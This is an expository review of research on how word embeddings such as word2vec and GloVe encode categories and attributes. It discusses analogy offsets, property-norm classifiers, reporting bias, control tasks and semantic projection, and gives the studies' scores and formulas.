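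In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found that the analogy still holds after deleting all sentences in which *king* occurs with *queen*, *man* with *woman*, and so on for the other pairs. The attribute model can explain this. With eight attributes, each word has 256 entries in the table, and only one is for its partner of the other gender. The other 255 still show which words are female. The position of *queen* can come from its co-occurrences with *her* and *actress*, even if it never occurs near *king*.

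Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia by erasing the co-occurrences of the matched pairs for one relation at a time. Accuracy hardly changed. In simulations, accuracy with eight dimensions was perfect whether they erased the pairs for the strongest attribute or the weakest. These results fit the attribute model much better than the paraphrase account, which depends on *king* occurring with *woman* and *man* with *queen*. A later paper, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to continuous attributes such as time of year and latitude.

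### Attributes that are not independent

The model predicts perfectly parallel offsets, but the average cosine measured for word2vec was 0.295 for inflections and lower for other relations. Noise can account for part of the gap. Korchinski and colleagues also describe ambiguous words such as *bank* as a complication, because one vector has to represent several lists of attributes.

Attributes can also change each other's effects. A queen may be a ruler or a king's wife, so being female changes the typical contexts of a royal word in ways that don't carry over to *man* and *woman*. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for the effect of such an interaction on two binary concepts. They studied neural networks trained on labelled data, but the geometry is the same. If λ is the eigenvalue of one concept and λ′ the eigenvalue of its interaction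 with the other, the cosine between the two offsets for the first concept is

$$\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad\nu=\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda}$$

In the royal example, raw ratios give a ν of 0.6 and therefore the cosine of 0.25 above. If interactions alone kept inflection offsets from being parallel, a cosine of 0.295 would require an interaction about half as strong as the attribute itself. Offsets can therefore be far from parallel even when independence is a useful approximation.

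The two-valued version also requires every attribute to apply to every word, but *justice* has no colour. Korchinski and colleagues therefore added a third, neutral value, and the contrast between +1 and −1 kept nearly the same eigenvalue. For simplicity, they made all three values equally common, so their test doesn't cover an attribute such as being yellow, which is relevant to only a small share of the vocabulary.

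Categories fit the model even less well because they are nested. The difference between a bird and a fish, for example, applies only to animals. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) replaces independent attributes with distance in a tree of concepts from WordNet. *Bird* is one step from *animal*, two from *fish* and four from *flower*. On average, words closer in the tree occur together more often, and this effect shrinks roughly exponentially with distance.

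From this, they prove that the strongest patterns divide the tree into broad categories first, then into narrower ones. In a small tree of organisms, the first pattern gives all words the same sign. The second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet and in the output vectors of Google's language model Gemma 2B.

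Vectors of this kind can encode categories well without giving them a constant offset. With the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for organisms, the predicted cosine between the offset from *bird* to *animal* and the offset from *flower* to *plant* is only 0.03. It is 0.35 between the offsets from *bird* and *fish* to their shared category, *animal*. 3CosAdd should therefore do poorly at naming categories, even when the vectors separate animals from plants more strongly than any other groups in the tree.

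## Classifiers trained on property lists: categories are predicted well, attributes poorly

If the vectors for animals and plants lie in separate regions, a trained classifier should tell them apart even when 3CosAdd does not return the name of either category. Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, using single nouns instead of pairs. They trained one classifier for each of 20 properties, such as being a bird, being yellow or being dangerous. With word2vec vectors, the average score was 0.78 for categories and 0.34 for attributes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

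### The McRae norms

The labels came from the McRae norms, a set of property norms that the psychologist Ken McRae and three colleagues published in 2005. About 30 people listed properties for each noun, which named a concrete thing, and the norms keep a property only if at least five of them wrote it. Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015), in *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, print some of the entries, with the number of people who gave each answer:

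| *cucumber* | *shrimp* | *dress* |
|---|---|---|
| a vegetable, 25 | is edible, 19 | clothing, 21 |
| eaten in salads, 24 | is small, 17 | worn by women, 15 |
| is green, 23 | lives in water, 12 | is feminine, 10 |
| is long, 15 | is pink, 11 | is formal, 10 |

The norms cover 541 nouns and 2,526 properties. The average noun has about 13 properties, but the average property belongs to fewer than three nouns, far too few to train a classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore kept only properties with at least 25 nouns. They also dropped attributes that seemed equivalent to a category, as having feathers is to being a bird. This left seven taxonomic properties and 13 attributive ones. The results for attributes therefore concern those that cut across categories. A classifier for having feathers would probably have done about as well as the one for birds.

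For each property, the positive examples were the nouns people had listed it for, and all the other nouns were negative examples. Rubinstein and colleagues tested four published sets of vectors: word2vec, GloVe, dependency word2vec and Distributional Memory. Dependency word2vec is a version of skip-gram in which a word's contexts are the words grammatically linked to it, such as the verb it is the object of. Distributional Memory is a count-based set with 5,000 numbers per word, which also draws on grammatical links and recurring phrases.

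The classifiers were linear support vector machines, which separate positive from negative examples with a flat boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. To test them on new nouns, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They split the nouns into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

### What counts as a good score

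The seven categories have 42 nouns on average, so always saying no would give an accuracy of about 92%. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore used the F-score, which gives no credit for correct noes. It combines precision, the share of yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of positive nouns that the classifier finds:

$$F=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

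Suppose a category has 42 nouns, and a classifier labels 42 nouns as members, 33 of them correctly. Precision and recall are then both 33/42, and the F-score is 0.79, about the same as word2vec's average for categories. The 13 attributes have 61 nouns each on average. If a classifier labels 61 nouns as having such an attribute, 21 correctly and 40 incorrectly, its F-score is 0.34, which is word2vec's average for attributes.

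Guessing scores more than zero, however. Let π be the share of nouns that have the property, and suppose a classifier ignores the vectors and says yes at random with probability *q*. Its precision is about π and its recall about *q*, so

$$F\approx\frac{2\pi q}{\pi+q}$$

This rises with *q*, so the best blind strategy is to label every noun positive, which gives 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.14 with 42 positive nouns out of 541, and 0.20 with 61. The category classifiers are therefore far above this baseline, and the attribute classifiers are only slightly above it. The attributes had more positive examples to learn from, on average, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why they did worse.

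### Scores for categories and attributes

The gap appeared with all four sets of vectors. Rubinstein and colleagues also trained regressions to predict how many people had listed a property for each noun. *White*, for instance, is a prominent property of a swan, a less prominent one of a house, and not a property of a hammer at all. The table gives the average F-scores and the average correlations between predicted and actual values:

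| Vectors | F-score, categories | F-score, attributes | Correlation, categories | Correlation, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Distributional Memory | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Dependency word2vec | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Some of the F-scores for single properties were:

| Property | Word2vec | Dependency word2vec |
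|---|---|---|
| a fruit | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| a bird | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| clothing | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| a mammal | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| is dangerous | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| is large | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| is green | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| is loud | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| is yellow | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| is white | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For each set of vectors, even the category with the lowest F-score beat the attribute with the highest. Decision trees and a method that copies the labels of the nearest nouns did worse overall than the support vector machines, and the gap between categories and attributes remained.

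Scores vary widely among the attributes. *Dangerous* scores more than twice as high as *white*, and *green* scores well above the other single colours, possibly because many of the green things in the norms are vegetables. The scores for *white* and *yellow* are close to the average floor of 0.20, but each property has its own floor, which is as low as 0.09 for a property with only 25 nouns, so even the worst classifiers may have learned something. Rubinstein and colleagues write that the vectors "fail" to predict attributes. That is a fair description of how useful the predictions are, but it is too strong if it means that the vectors contain no information about attributes.

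### Categories as bundles of properties

On a poster about the work, Rubinstein and colleagues contrast "bananas are fruit" with "bananas are yellow". They suggest that the first is easier to learn because a category involves many attributes. Animals usually have legs and mouths, make sounds and can be killed. Each attribute may leave only a weak trace in text, but together the traces separate animals from other things. White things have little in common except being white, so a classifier for *white* has only one weak trace to rely on.

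A made-up example shows roughly how much bundling can help. Suppose each property shifts a noun's vector along its own direction by half a standard deviation, relative to the random scatter of the vectors. For a single property that half the nouns have, the best boundary sorts about 60% of them correctly. Suppose instead that the members of a category share 16 such properties, with shifts at right angles to one another, and the other nouns have none of them. The two groups are then 0.5 × √16 = 2 standard deviations apart, and the best boundary sorts 84% correctly, even though each individual property is as hard to detect as before. The bundling explanation also fits Nava and Wyart's finding that the strongest patterns in co-occurrence separate broad categories.

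Rubinstein and colleagues checked the first half of their explanation, that categories come in bundles. For each of the 20 properties, they found the five others whose values across all 541 nouns correlated with it most. The average correlation with these five was 0.62 for categories and 0.32 for attributes. The difference is large partly because the researchers had already dropped attributes that closely track a category. The check also used only the norms, so it cannot show that bundling is why the classifiers succeeded. It would be better evidence if attributes that come in bundles were easier to predict than other attributes, and later studies with more properties provide some evidence that they are.

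### Recognizing birds without the word *bird*

Classifiers can predict categories well even though offsets seldom found the right category in the analogy tests, because the two tasks are different. 3CosAdd has to pick out the word *bird* from the whole vocabulary. The classifier for birds learns from dozens of labelled birds where such words lie, and then only has to classify *robin* as a bird or not. It never uses the vector for *bird*, so it can succeed even if that vector is far from the vectors for individual birds.

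Several researchers also trained classifiers on pairs of words, such as *dog* and *animal*, to predict whether the second names a category of the first, and reported good results. In 2015, Levy, Remus and colleagues argued in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* that such classifiers do not learn a relation between the two words. If the training data contain *dog* and *animal*, *cat* and *animal*, and *horse* and *animal*, all labelled yes, a classifier can learn to output yes whenever the second word is *animal*. They called this lexical memorization. Keeping the test words out of the training data prevents this, but the classifier can still learn to recognize typical category words and ignore the first word.

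A linear classifier cannot avoid the problem. If *x* is the vector of the first word and *y* that of the second, its score for the pair is

$$s(x,y)=u\cdot x+v\cdot y+b$$

where *u* and *v* are weights and *b* is a constant. Each word adds its own amount, whatever the other word is, so

$$s(\textit{dog},\textit{animal})+s(\textit{banana},\textit{fruit})=s(\textit{dog},\textit{fruit})+s(\textit{banana},\textit{animal})$$

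If the classifier correctly accepts both pairs on the left, their scores are positive, so the sum on the right is positive too. The classifier must therefore also accept at least one of the wrong pairs. A linear classifier given only the offset *y* − *x* has the same limitation, because its score is also the sum of a separate term for each word.

Rubinstein and colleagues avoided this shortcut by training a separate classifier for each category and testing it on new nouns. Their scores are good evidence that the vectors group birds together, but they don't show whether the vectors encode a relation between *robin* and *bird*.

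### Predicting a whole list of properties

Training a separate classifier for each property works only for the few properties with enough examples. Făgărășan and colleagues instead trained one linear map from a noun's word vector to its entire list of properties in the McRae norms. They trained it on 400 nouns, used it to predict lists for another 138, and compared each predicted list with the real lists of all the nouns in the norms.

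With compressed count vectors, the most similar real list belonged to the right noun only 3% of the time, but the right noun was among the top 20 for 49% of the test nouns. Word2vec got 1% and 44%, and chance would put the right noun in the top 20 less than 4% of the time. The predictions were usually in the right area without identifying the exact thing, as in these examples from the count vectors:

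| Noun | Nouns with the most similar lists | Top predicted properties |
|---|---|---|
| *sparrow* | *starling*, *finch*, *partridge* | a bird, flies, has feathers, has a beak |
| *jar* | *bucket*, *strainer*, *pot* | made of plastic, is round, made of metal |
| *seaweed* | *shrimp*, *perch*, *trout* | is edible, lives in water, is green, swims |

Seaweed's vector is presumably close to those of edible sea creatures, so the map mistakenly gives it their properties, including swimming. Făgărășan and colleagues call the map too coarse, and suggest that the norms contain too few distinguishing properties for it to learn that a jar usually has a lid and a bucket does not. They don't report separate scores for categories and attributes, but their examples agree with the results of Rubinstein and colleagues, because the map correctly predicts the properties a noun shares with its neighbours but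 misses those that distinguish it.

A map of this kind also produces a list of properties for any word, even when the list makes no sense. For *love*, the top properties were being an animal, being made of metal and being sharp.

### Image vectors and perceptual properties

Word vectors may predict attributes poorly because people seldom write down what everyone can see. If so, vectors made from pictures should not have the same weakness. Collell and Moens (2016) compared the two kinds of vectors in *Is an Image Worth More than a Thousand Words?* They passed up to 500 photographs of each thing through AlexNet, a neural network trained to classify images, and averaged the network's internal vectors. They then trained linear support vector machines on these image vectors and on GloVe vectors to predict 43 McRae properties of 400 nouns.

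With GloVe, categories were easier to predict than most other types of property, as Rubinstein and colleagues had found. The same was true with the image vectors, and both kinds of vector did badly on properties of touch and sound, such as being soft. The gap therefore can't come entirely from what people leave out of texts. Collell and Moens extend the bundling explanation to images, suggesting that some properties are hard to predict because the things that have them don't look alike and their names don't appear in similar contexts.

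Image vectors were still generally better for colour, shape and movement, and GloVe was better for what things are used for and for general knowledge about them. The exceptions also depended on how much the things had in common. Image vectors did better on birds, which look alike. GloVe did better on weapons, which include rocks, bows and rifles, and on having a handle, even though handles are visible.

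Lucy and Gauthier (2017) asked in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?* whether word vectors are particularly weak at encoding perceptual properties. After a pilot with the McRae norms, they tested their hypothesis on the CSLB norms, which were collected in Cambridge. CSLB keeps any property that at least two people named, which gave them 775 properties with at least five nouns each. They trained a logistic regression for each property and compared the median F-score of perceptual properties (visual and other sensory ones) with that of categories and functions combined.

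With word2vec, the perceptual properties scored 7 to 21 percentage points lower (a 95% confidence interval), and with GloVe vectors trained on web pages, 8 to 24 points lower. With GloVe vectors trained on much less text, from Wikipedia and news, the interval ran from −1 to 16, so there may have been no difference. Functions scored far lower than perceptual properties with those vectors. The result supports Rubinstein and colleagues less than it may seem to, because the comparison groups functions, which are attributes, with categories. The F-scores also can't be compared with those of Rubinstein and colleagues, because Lucy and Gauthier don't make clear whether they held out nouns for the final scores, as they did when deciding how strongly to penalize large weights.

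Single properties in the study tell more about why some are hard. With the GloVe vectors trained on web pages, these were some of the properties on either side of an F-score of 50%:

| Type | Below 50% | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Category | a home, a vessel, an ingredient | seafood, a boat, a tool |
| Visual | is triangular, is curved | has whiskers, has a shell |
| Other senses | is chewy, is solid | is juicy, is hard |
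| Function | is carried, is for weddings | is edible, does chop |

Whiskers belong mostly to furry animals, which share many other properties, while triangular things share very few. The low-scoring categories are loose, since an ingredient can be almost any food and a vessel can be a ship or a jug. These examples fit the idea that a property's score depends on how much the things with that property have in common, whether or not it is a category. But Lucy and Gauthier chose them as illustrations, so they can't replace a count over all the properties.

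### Properties that nobody mentioned

Property norms record the properties that came to people's minds, so they omit many that are true. People may leave teeth off the list for *cat* even though they know cats have teeth, yet the classifiers treat every unlisted property as absent. Herbelot and Vecchi (2015) note in *Building a shared world* that the McRae norms list an axe as dangerous and as having a blade, but list neither property for a hatchet. A classifier that correctly predicted that a hatchet is dangerous would therefore be marked wrong.

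Herbelot and Vecchi's own experiment suggests that such gaps can hold scores down. They used a version of the McRae norms in which three annotators had marked how many members of a kind have each listed property: all, most, some, few or none. The annotations say, for instance, that all apes are muscular and some live on coasts. Herbelot and Vecchi converted these labels to numbers between 0 and 1 and trained a linear map to predict them from compressed count vectors. On new nouns, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the annotations, compared with 0.62 between annotators.

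Herbelot and Vecchi then added a smaller dataset in which someone had labelled each of 72 animals for all 54 properties. For the animals in the McRae norms, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.67, about the same as the agreement between annotators. For everything else, it stayed at 0.35. The word vectors were the same before and after, so the low score for animals must have come partly from the labels. Equally complete labels for other kinds of things might help too, but Herbelot and Vecchi had none to test.

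But missing labels are unlikely to explain all the low scores for attributes. Suppose a property is true of 100 nouns and people listed it for 61. A perfect classifier would label all 100 as having the property, so its recall would be 1, its precision 0.61 and its F-score 0.76. It would score as low as 0.21, word2vec's score for *yellow*, only if people had left the property out for 88% of yellow things. Since they listed it for at least 25 nouns, at least 213 of the 541 nouns would have to name yellow things, which is implausible. Omissions could be more common for vaguer properties, such as being large or dangerous. This calculation also doesn't include the effect of missing labels on training, where they teach the classifier that a hatchet is not dangerous.

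Researchers have since used language models to help produce better norms. For the NOVA norms (*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, 2025), people still wrote the properties, and language models did much of the cleanup. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) went further, using GPT-4o to label whether each of 1,854 nouns had each of 278 properties from the McRae norms, over 515,000 combinations in all. The number of nouns labelled as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, a twelvefold increase, although the list of nouns was only about three and a half times as long. In a check on ten properties, GPT-4o's labels matched 94 to 100% of the positive labels from people, but this check would not catch properties that the model wrongly added.

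With the gaps in the norms filled, Oneata and colleagues again found that categories were among the easiest properties to predict, so the advantage of categories is not just a result of incomplete norms. Logistic regressions on GloVe vectors had an average F-score of 0.51 over all 278 properties, compared with 0.11 for random guessing. However, a model trained on text supplied the labels, and its judgements may follow the same patterns that shape the word vectors.

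Taste and movement attributes were about as easy to predict as categories. Oneata and colleagues point out that these attributes mostly apply within a single category. Only food tastes sweet, for example, and only animals eat grass. For each property, they measured what share of its nouns belonged to one broad category. The classifiers tended to do better when this share was larger, with a correlation of 0.56 for GloVe and 0.58 for FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses the spelling of words. The correlation was 0.34 for an image network with random, untrained weights, so part of the effect may not come from what the vectors learned from text.

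Testing the bundling explanation required a count over many properties, and this one supports it fairly well. It also makes the successes with attributes harder to interpret. A classifier trained to find sweet things can score well by finding food, and one trained to find grass-eaters can score well by finding animals, so a good F-score for an attribute may still measure how well the classifier finds a category.

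## Whether attributes are missing from the vectors or hard to read out

Low scores for attributes such as being yellow have several possible causes, and some of them would leave plenty of information about attributes in the vectors. Four explanations are worth separating, because they predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Reporting bias: people seldom write down the obvious, so the text lacks the information | No readout of text-based vectors does well, and vectors made from images do better |
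| Weak signal: the text contains the information, but it has little effect on the vectors | Readouts beat chance but make many mistakes |
| Wrong labels: property norms omit many true properties | Scores rise once someone checks every label |
| Unlike things: the readout has to find what lemons and taxis have in common | Scores rise when the readout compares only things of one kind |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, if people mention the colour of bananas only occasionally, reporting bias would itself cause a weak signal.

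### What people leave out of text

People rarely write that bananas are yellow, because their readers already know. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A green banana is worth mentioning more than a yellow one, so the colour words near *banana* can be misleading as well as rare.

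The paper compared the colours that text mentions for objects with the objects' true colours. Some objects usually have a single colour, some have two to four, and some can be any colour. On all but one measure, the text matched the true colours better for objects with several possible colours than for objects with only one. This result is expected from reporting bias, since a writer has more reason to mention the colour of a car than that of a banana.

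Sommerauer (2022), in *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, looked for traces of 21 properties in Wikipedia and in a large collection of news. For each property, Sommerauer compared nouns that have it with nouns of the same kind that lack it, such as *seagull* and *penguin* for flying. A program picked out the neighbouring words, at most two words away, that best separated the two groups. Sommerauer then checked by hand which of these words express the property itself:

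| Property | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 23 of 1,114 | 6 of 627 |
| flies | 9 of 952 | 5 of 55 |
| hot | 3 of 84 | 8 of 92 |
| red | 1 of 1,767 | 1 of 1,275 |
| yellow | 1 of 52 | 0 of 111 |
| lays eggs | 2 of 74 | 0 of 26 |
| square | 0 of 1,504 | 0 of 441 |

These are counts of distinct words, and one word can be enough if it is frequent. *Red*, for example, had some of the strongest direct evidence of any property, although only one word expressed it.

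The table gives some support to reporting bias, but it doesn't divide neatly into things people can see and things they can't. *Hot* has direct evidence in both collections, while laying eggs, a fact about biology, has none in Wikipedia. Classifiers could still do well on egg-laying with vectors trained on Wikipedia because most of the separating words were indirect clues. For example, sweet things occur near the names of other sweet things, and aircraft occur near *pilot*.

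Sommerauer also tested some predictions about which properties writers mention. Properties that make an activity possible, such as the roundness of a bowling ball, had more direct evidence than properties that follow from a thing's category. So did properties with a few possible values, such as the colour of an apple. The results are tentative because some of these comparisons rest on few examples and many nouns fit more than one description, but they agree with the colour results in *The World of an Octopus*.

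### Full-vector similarity against a trained classifier

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tried to separate information about a property from general similarity. They started from the CSLB norms and added checked negative examples, because a property may be true of a concept even if the norms don't list it. They inferred some negatives by logic, since food almost never has wheels. For others, they took words close to the positive examples, such as the neighbours of *car* and *sledge* for having wheels, and asked people whether the property applied. They kept only the clear cases.

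They then compared two kinds of readout on word2vec vectors:

1. **Full-vector similarity.** Average the vectors of the known positive examples, and label the words nearest to this average as having the property. The number of words ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the researchers reported the best result.
2. **A trained classifier.** Train a logistic regression or a small neural network on all the examples except one, and test it on the one left out.

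If both methods do well, the things with the property may simply be alike. If only the classifier does well, Sommerauer and Fokkens take this as a sign that the vectors encode the property. If both do badly, the vectors may not encode it.

The table gives the F-scores. Scores for the three properties marked with an asterisk come from the smaller sets in which people had judged every word. The last column gives a calculated floor, the score for labelling every word as positive.

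| Property | Words with / without it | Similarity | Logistic regression | Neural network | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| red | 29 / 80 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| black | 42 / 89 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| found in seas* | 47 / 28 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
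| kills* | 67 / 49 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| dangerous* | 131 / 84 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens cautiously concluded that word vectors encode properties that affect how a thing interacts with the world, such as being dangerous, but not colours such as yellow and red. They had predicted this pattern before running the tests. The results for *black* and *made of wood* did not fit the prediction, which they attributed to the examples they used. Most of the negative examples for *made of wood* were animals and food, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing those.

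The contrast between danger and colour is much less clear when the scores are compared with those of a program that always answers yes. That program scores 0.76 on the danger set, because most of the words in the set name dangerous things. The similarity method scored less than that, so it is a poor baseline for judging the classifiers. The neural network beat the always-yes program by 0.10 for *dangerous* and by 0.23 for *yellow*, although the logistic regression beat that program by only 0.06 for *yellow*. These scores can't show that the vectors encode danger better than they encode yellow.

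Individual predictions are more persuasive. The classifiers correctly labelled *rhinoceros* as dangerous and *zebra* and *giraffe* as harmless, while the similarity method labelled no animals as dangerous because its average vector was close to those of weapons. The classifiers also correctly labelled *cocaine* as dangerous and *sled* as having no wheels, and the neural network correctly labelled *imitation pistol* as not dangerous. But these are selected successes, and a classifier could get some of them right from narrower categories, such as drugs.

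An earlier run on the unchecked norms gave clearer evidence about properties that unlike things share. For each property, the researchers calculated the average cosine between the words for things that have it, which is low when the things are a mixed group. Across properties, the rank correlation between this average and the F-score was 0.72 for the similarity method, 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.59 for the neural network. Training a classifier therefore reduces the dependence on similarity but doesn't remove it.

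### Seagulls, penguins and a stricter control

*Towards interpretable, data-derived distributional meaning representations for reasoning* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2019) proposed a dataset in which general similarity between words would not be enough to tell whether they share a property. Seagulls and penguins are similar, for example, but only seagulls fly. Sommerauer used the finished dataset to test 21 properties with vectors trained on Wikipedia, news, and the Google News text from the earlier study.

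The main addition was a control task, adapted from work by Hewitt and Liang. To build a control for flying, a program picks a random word from the set, adds its nearest neighbour, then adds that word's nearest neighbour, and so on. It stops when the chain has as many words as the set has flying things. The words in the chain count as positive and the rest as negative. These labels mean nothing, but a classifier can predict them fairly well because the words in the chain are similar. Sommerauer repeated this ten times per property and calculated

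$$\text{selectivity}=F_{\text{property}}-F_{\text{control}}$$

This *F* averages the F-scores for yes and no answers, so it isn't comparable with the earlier scores. The controls were demanding, with average scores from 0.75 to 0.82. Random vectors scored 0.57.

Seven properties had positive selectivity with all three sets of vectors: flying, laying eggs, being juicy, being square, being used in cooking, having wheels, and having wings. Nine properties, including black, blue, green, red, hot and cold, did not have positive selectivity with any set. *Dangerous* and *yellow* did better than the control only with the Wikipedia vectors. The earlier conclusion about danger was based on the Google News vectors, with which *dangerous* did not do better than the control.

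Small datasets could have caused the failures, so Sommerauer built a comparison set for gender, in which words such as *nun* and *actress* were positive examples. Samples from this set had the same numbers of positive and negative words as the property sets. With the Wikipedia vectors, the gender classifier outperformed its control in every available sample, so a classifier can learn from this little data if the signal is strong.

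Sommerauer also looked at the hardest test words, those whose nearest neighbour in the training data had the opposite label. For flying, *duck* was hard because its nearest neighbour was *rabbit*. These are the results with the Wikipedia vectors:

| Property | Hard words correct | Hard words correct in the matching gender set |
|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 7 of 14 | 9 of 11 |
| flies | 5 of 12 | 4 of 7 |
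| has wheels | 3 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| sweet | 4 of 14 | 17 of 19 |
| red | 16 of 29 | 12 of 17 |
| black | 4 of 13 | 9 of 11 |
| yellow | 7 of 12 | 9 of 10 |

Sommerauer concludes from the overall pattern that the classifiers mostly learned narrow categories. On this account, the vector for *lemon* reflects that a lemon is a citrus fruit but does not separately reflect that it is yellow. The errors fit this well. After training on rabbits and deer, the classifiers wrongly labeled ducks and pheasants as unable to fly.

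The vectors may still contain information about colour. A program that copied the label of the nearest training word would get every hard word wrong, so 16 out of 29 for *red* suggests that the classifier used other information. The control task also favours properties whose examples lie close together. A chain of neighbours is fairly compact, while black things are spread across the whole vector space. Negative selectivity therefore means that black things are harder to pick out than a group of similar words, which is compatible with a weak signal.

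A 2018 competition tested the same ability directly, by asking which attributes distinguish two related things. Given *apple*, *banana* and *red*, a system had to decide whether being red distinguishes an apple from a banana. On about 5,000 such triples, a method that used cosine similarity scored 61% and the best system scored 75%, against an upper bound of 90% (Paperno 2022, *To the Limits of Distributional Semantics and Beyond*).

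### Projecting words onto a line between opposites

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used a readout that needs no labelled examples. To compare animals by size, they drew a line through the vector space from words for *small* to words for *large* and measured how far along it each animal lies. They represented each end with three words, $l_1,l_2,l_3$ for *large*, *big* and *huge*, and $m_1,m_2,m_3$ for *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and averaged the nine differences:

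$$s=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}(l_i-m_j)$$

The vector *s* equals the average of the vectors for the three *large* words minus the average of the vectors for the three *small* words. The score of a word *w* is its dot product with *s*. Dividing by the length of *s* would give the exact position along the line but would not change the order of the words.

Here is a made-up example with two numbers per word. If the *large* words average (3, 3) and the *small* words average (2, 1), then *s* is (1, 2), and five nouns might score as follows:

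| Word | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *mouse* | (4, 1) | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| *horse* | (4, 3) | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| *elephant* | (4, 4) | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| *sock* | (9, 1) | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| *coat* | (9, 3) | 9 + 6 = 15 |

The animals are in the right order, and so are the clothes, but the sock scores higher than the horse. The first number depends only on the category. It adds 4 to the score of every animal and 9 to the score of every piece of clothing, which can't change the order within either category. A projection can therefore rank items correctly within each category and still misrank them across categories.

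Grand and colleagues compared only things from the same category. They used GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words, nine categories (such as animals, cities, sports and first names) and 17 scales (such as size, danger, cost and wetness). Not every scale makes sense for every category, so they chose 56 combinations. For each one, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped four on which raters hardly agreed, leaving 52.

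The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. Gender produced the highest ones, up to 0.94 for first names, but leaving out the six gender tests lowers the median only to 0.44. The researchers also calculated how often the projection put two items in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50%. The median was 65%. The results for animals show how much the scales differ:

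| Scale | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| wetness | 0.79 | 76% |
| gender | 0.70 | 73% |
| size | 0.67 | 74% |
| danger | 0.60 | 70% |
| speed | 0.36 | 62% |
| intelligence | 0.08 | 55% |
| weight | 0.07 | 51% |
| loudness | −0.08 | 48% |

Other failures included the cost of cities (−0.16), the cost of clothing (−0.09), the size of cities (0.14), and whether people in a profession work indoors or outdoors (−0.13). Disagreement among the raters can't explain most of these failures, because when the researchers split the raters into two halves, the median correlation between the halves was 0.94.

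Large animals are usually heavy, so the line for size would probably have ordered the animals quite well by weight. If so, the vectors contain information relevant to weight, and the line for weight points in the wrong direction, perhaps because words for weight have many other uses, as in *heavy traffic* and *light music*. A failed projection is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is missing from the vectors.

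When the researchers used words from only one end of the line, such as *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation fell to 0.06. Subtracting the opposite word presumably helps by cancelling much of what the two words share, including that both are common adjectives. Even so, the nine differences for one scale were only loosely parallel. The average cosine between one of them and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, compared with 0.10 for differences from another scale.

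A few extreme animals, such as whales and mice, could have produced a high correlation alone. For the 32 combinations that were statistically significant on both measures, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so ordinary items also contributed to the correlations.

Narrow categories could still explain part of the success in reading out attributes. Wet animals are mostly fish and other sea creatures, so a line that separates fish from mammals would also separate most wet animals from dry ones, even if the vectors didn't encode wetness itself. The same is true of size, to a lesser degree, because insects are small.

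### Why projection can succeed where classifiers fail

Comparing things of one kind removes most of the differences between categories, and the results for danger suggest that this helps. Projections correlated with people's ratings of danger in all six categories that Grand and colleagues tested, from 0.38 for sports to 0.79 for weather. Sommerauer's classifiers, which had to rely on what dangerous animals, tools and substances have in common, beat the control with only one of three sets of vectors. The two studies used different vectors and scores, so this is not a controlled comparison.

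A projection also requires no fitting. A logistic regression on 300-dimensional vectors has to estimate 300 weights, often from a few dozen positive examples, so it easily overfits to those examples. The line for size is fixed in advance by six common words, whose vectors reflect a vast number of sentences. People also rated every item, so no ratings were missing.

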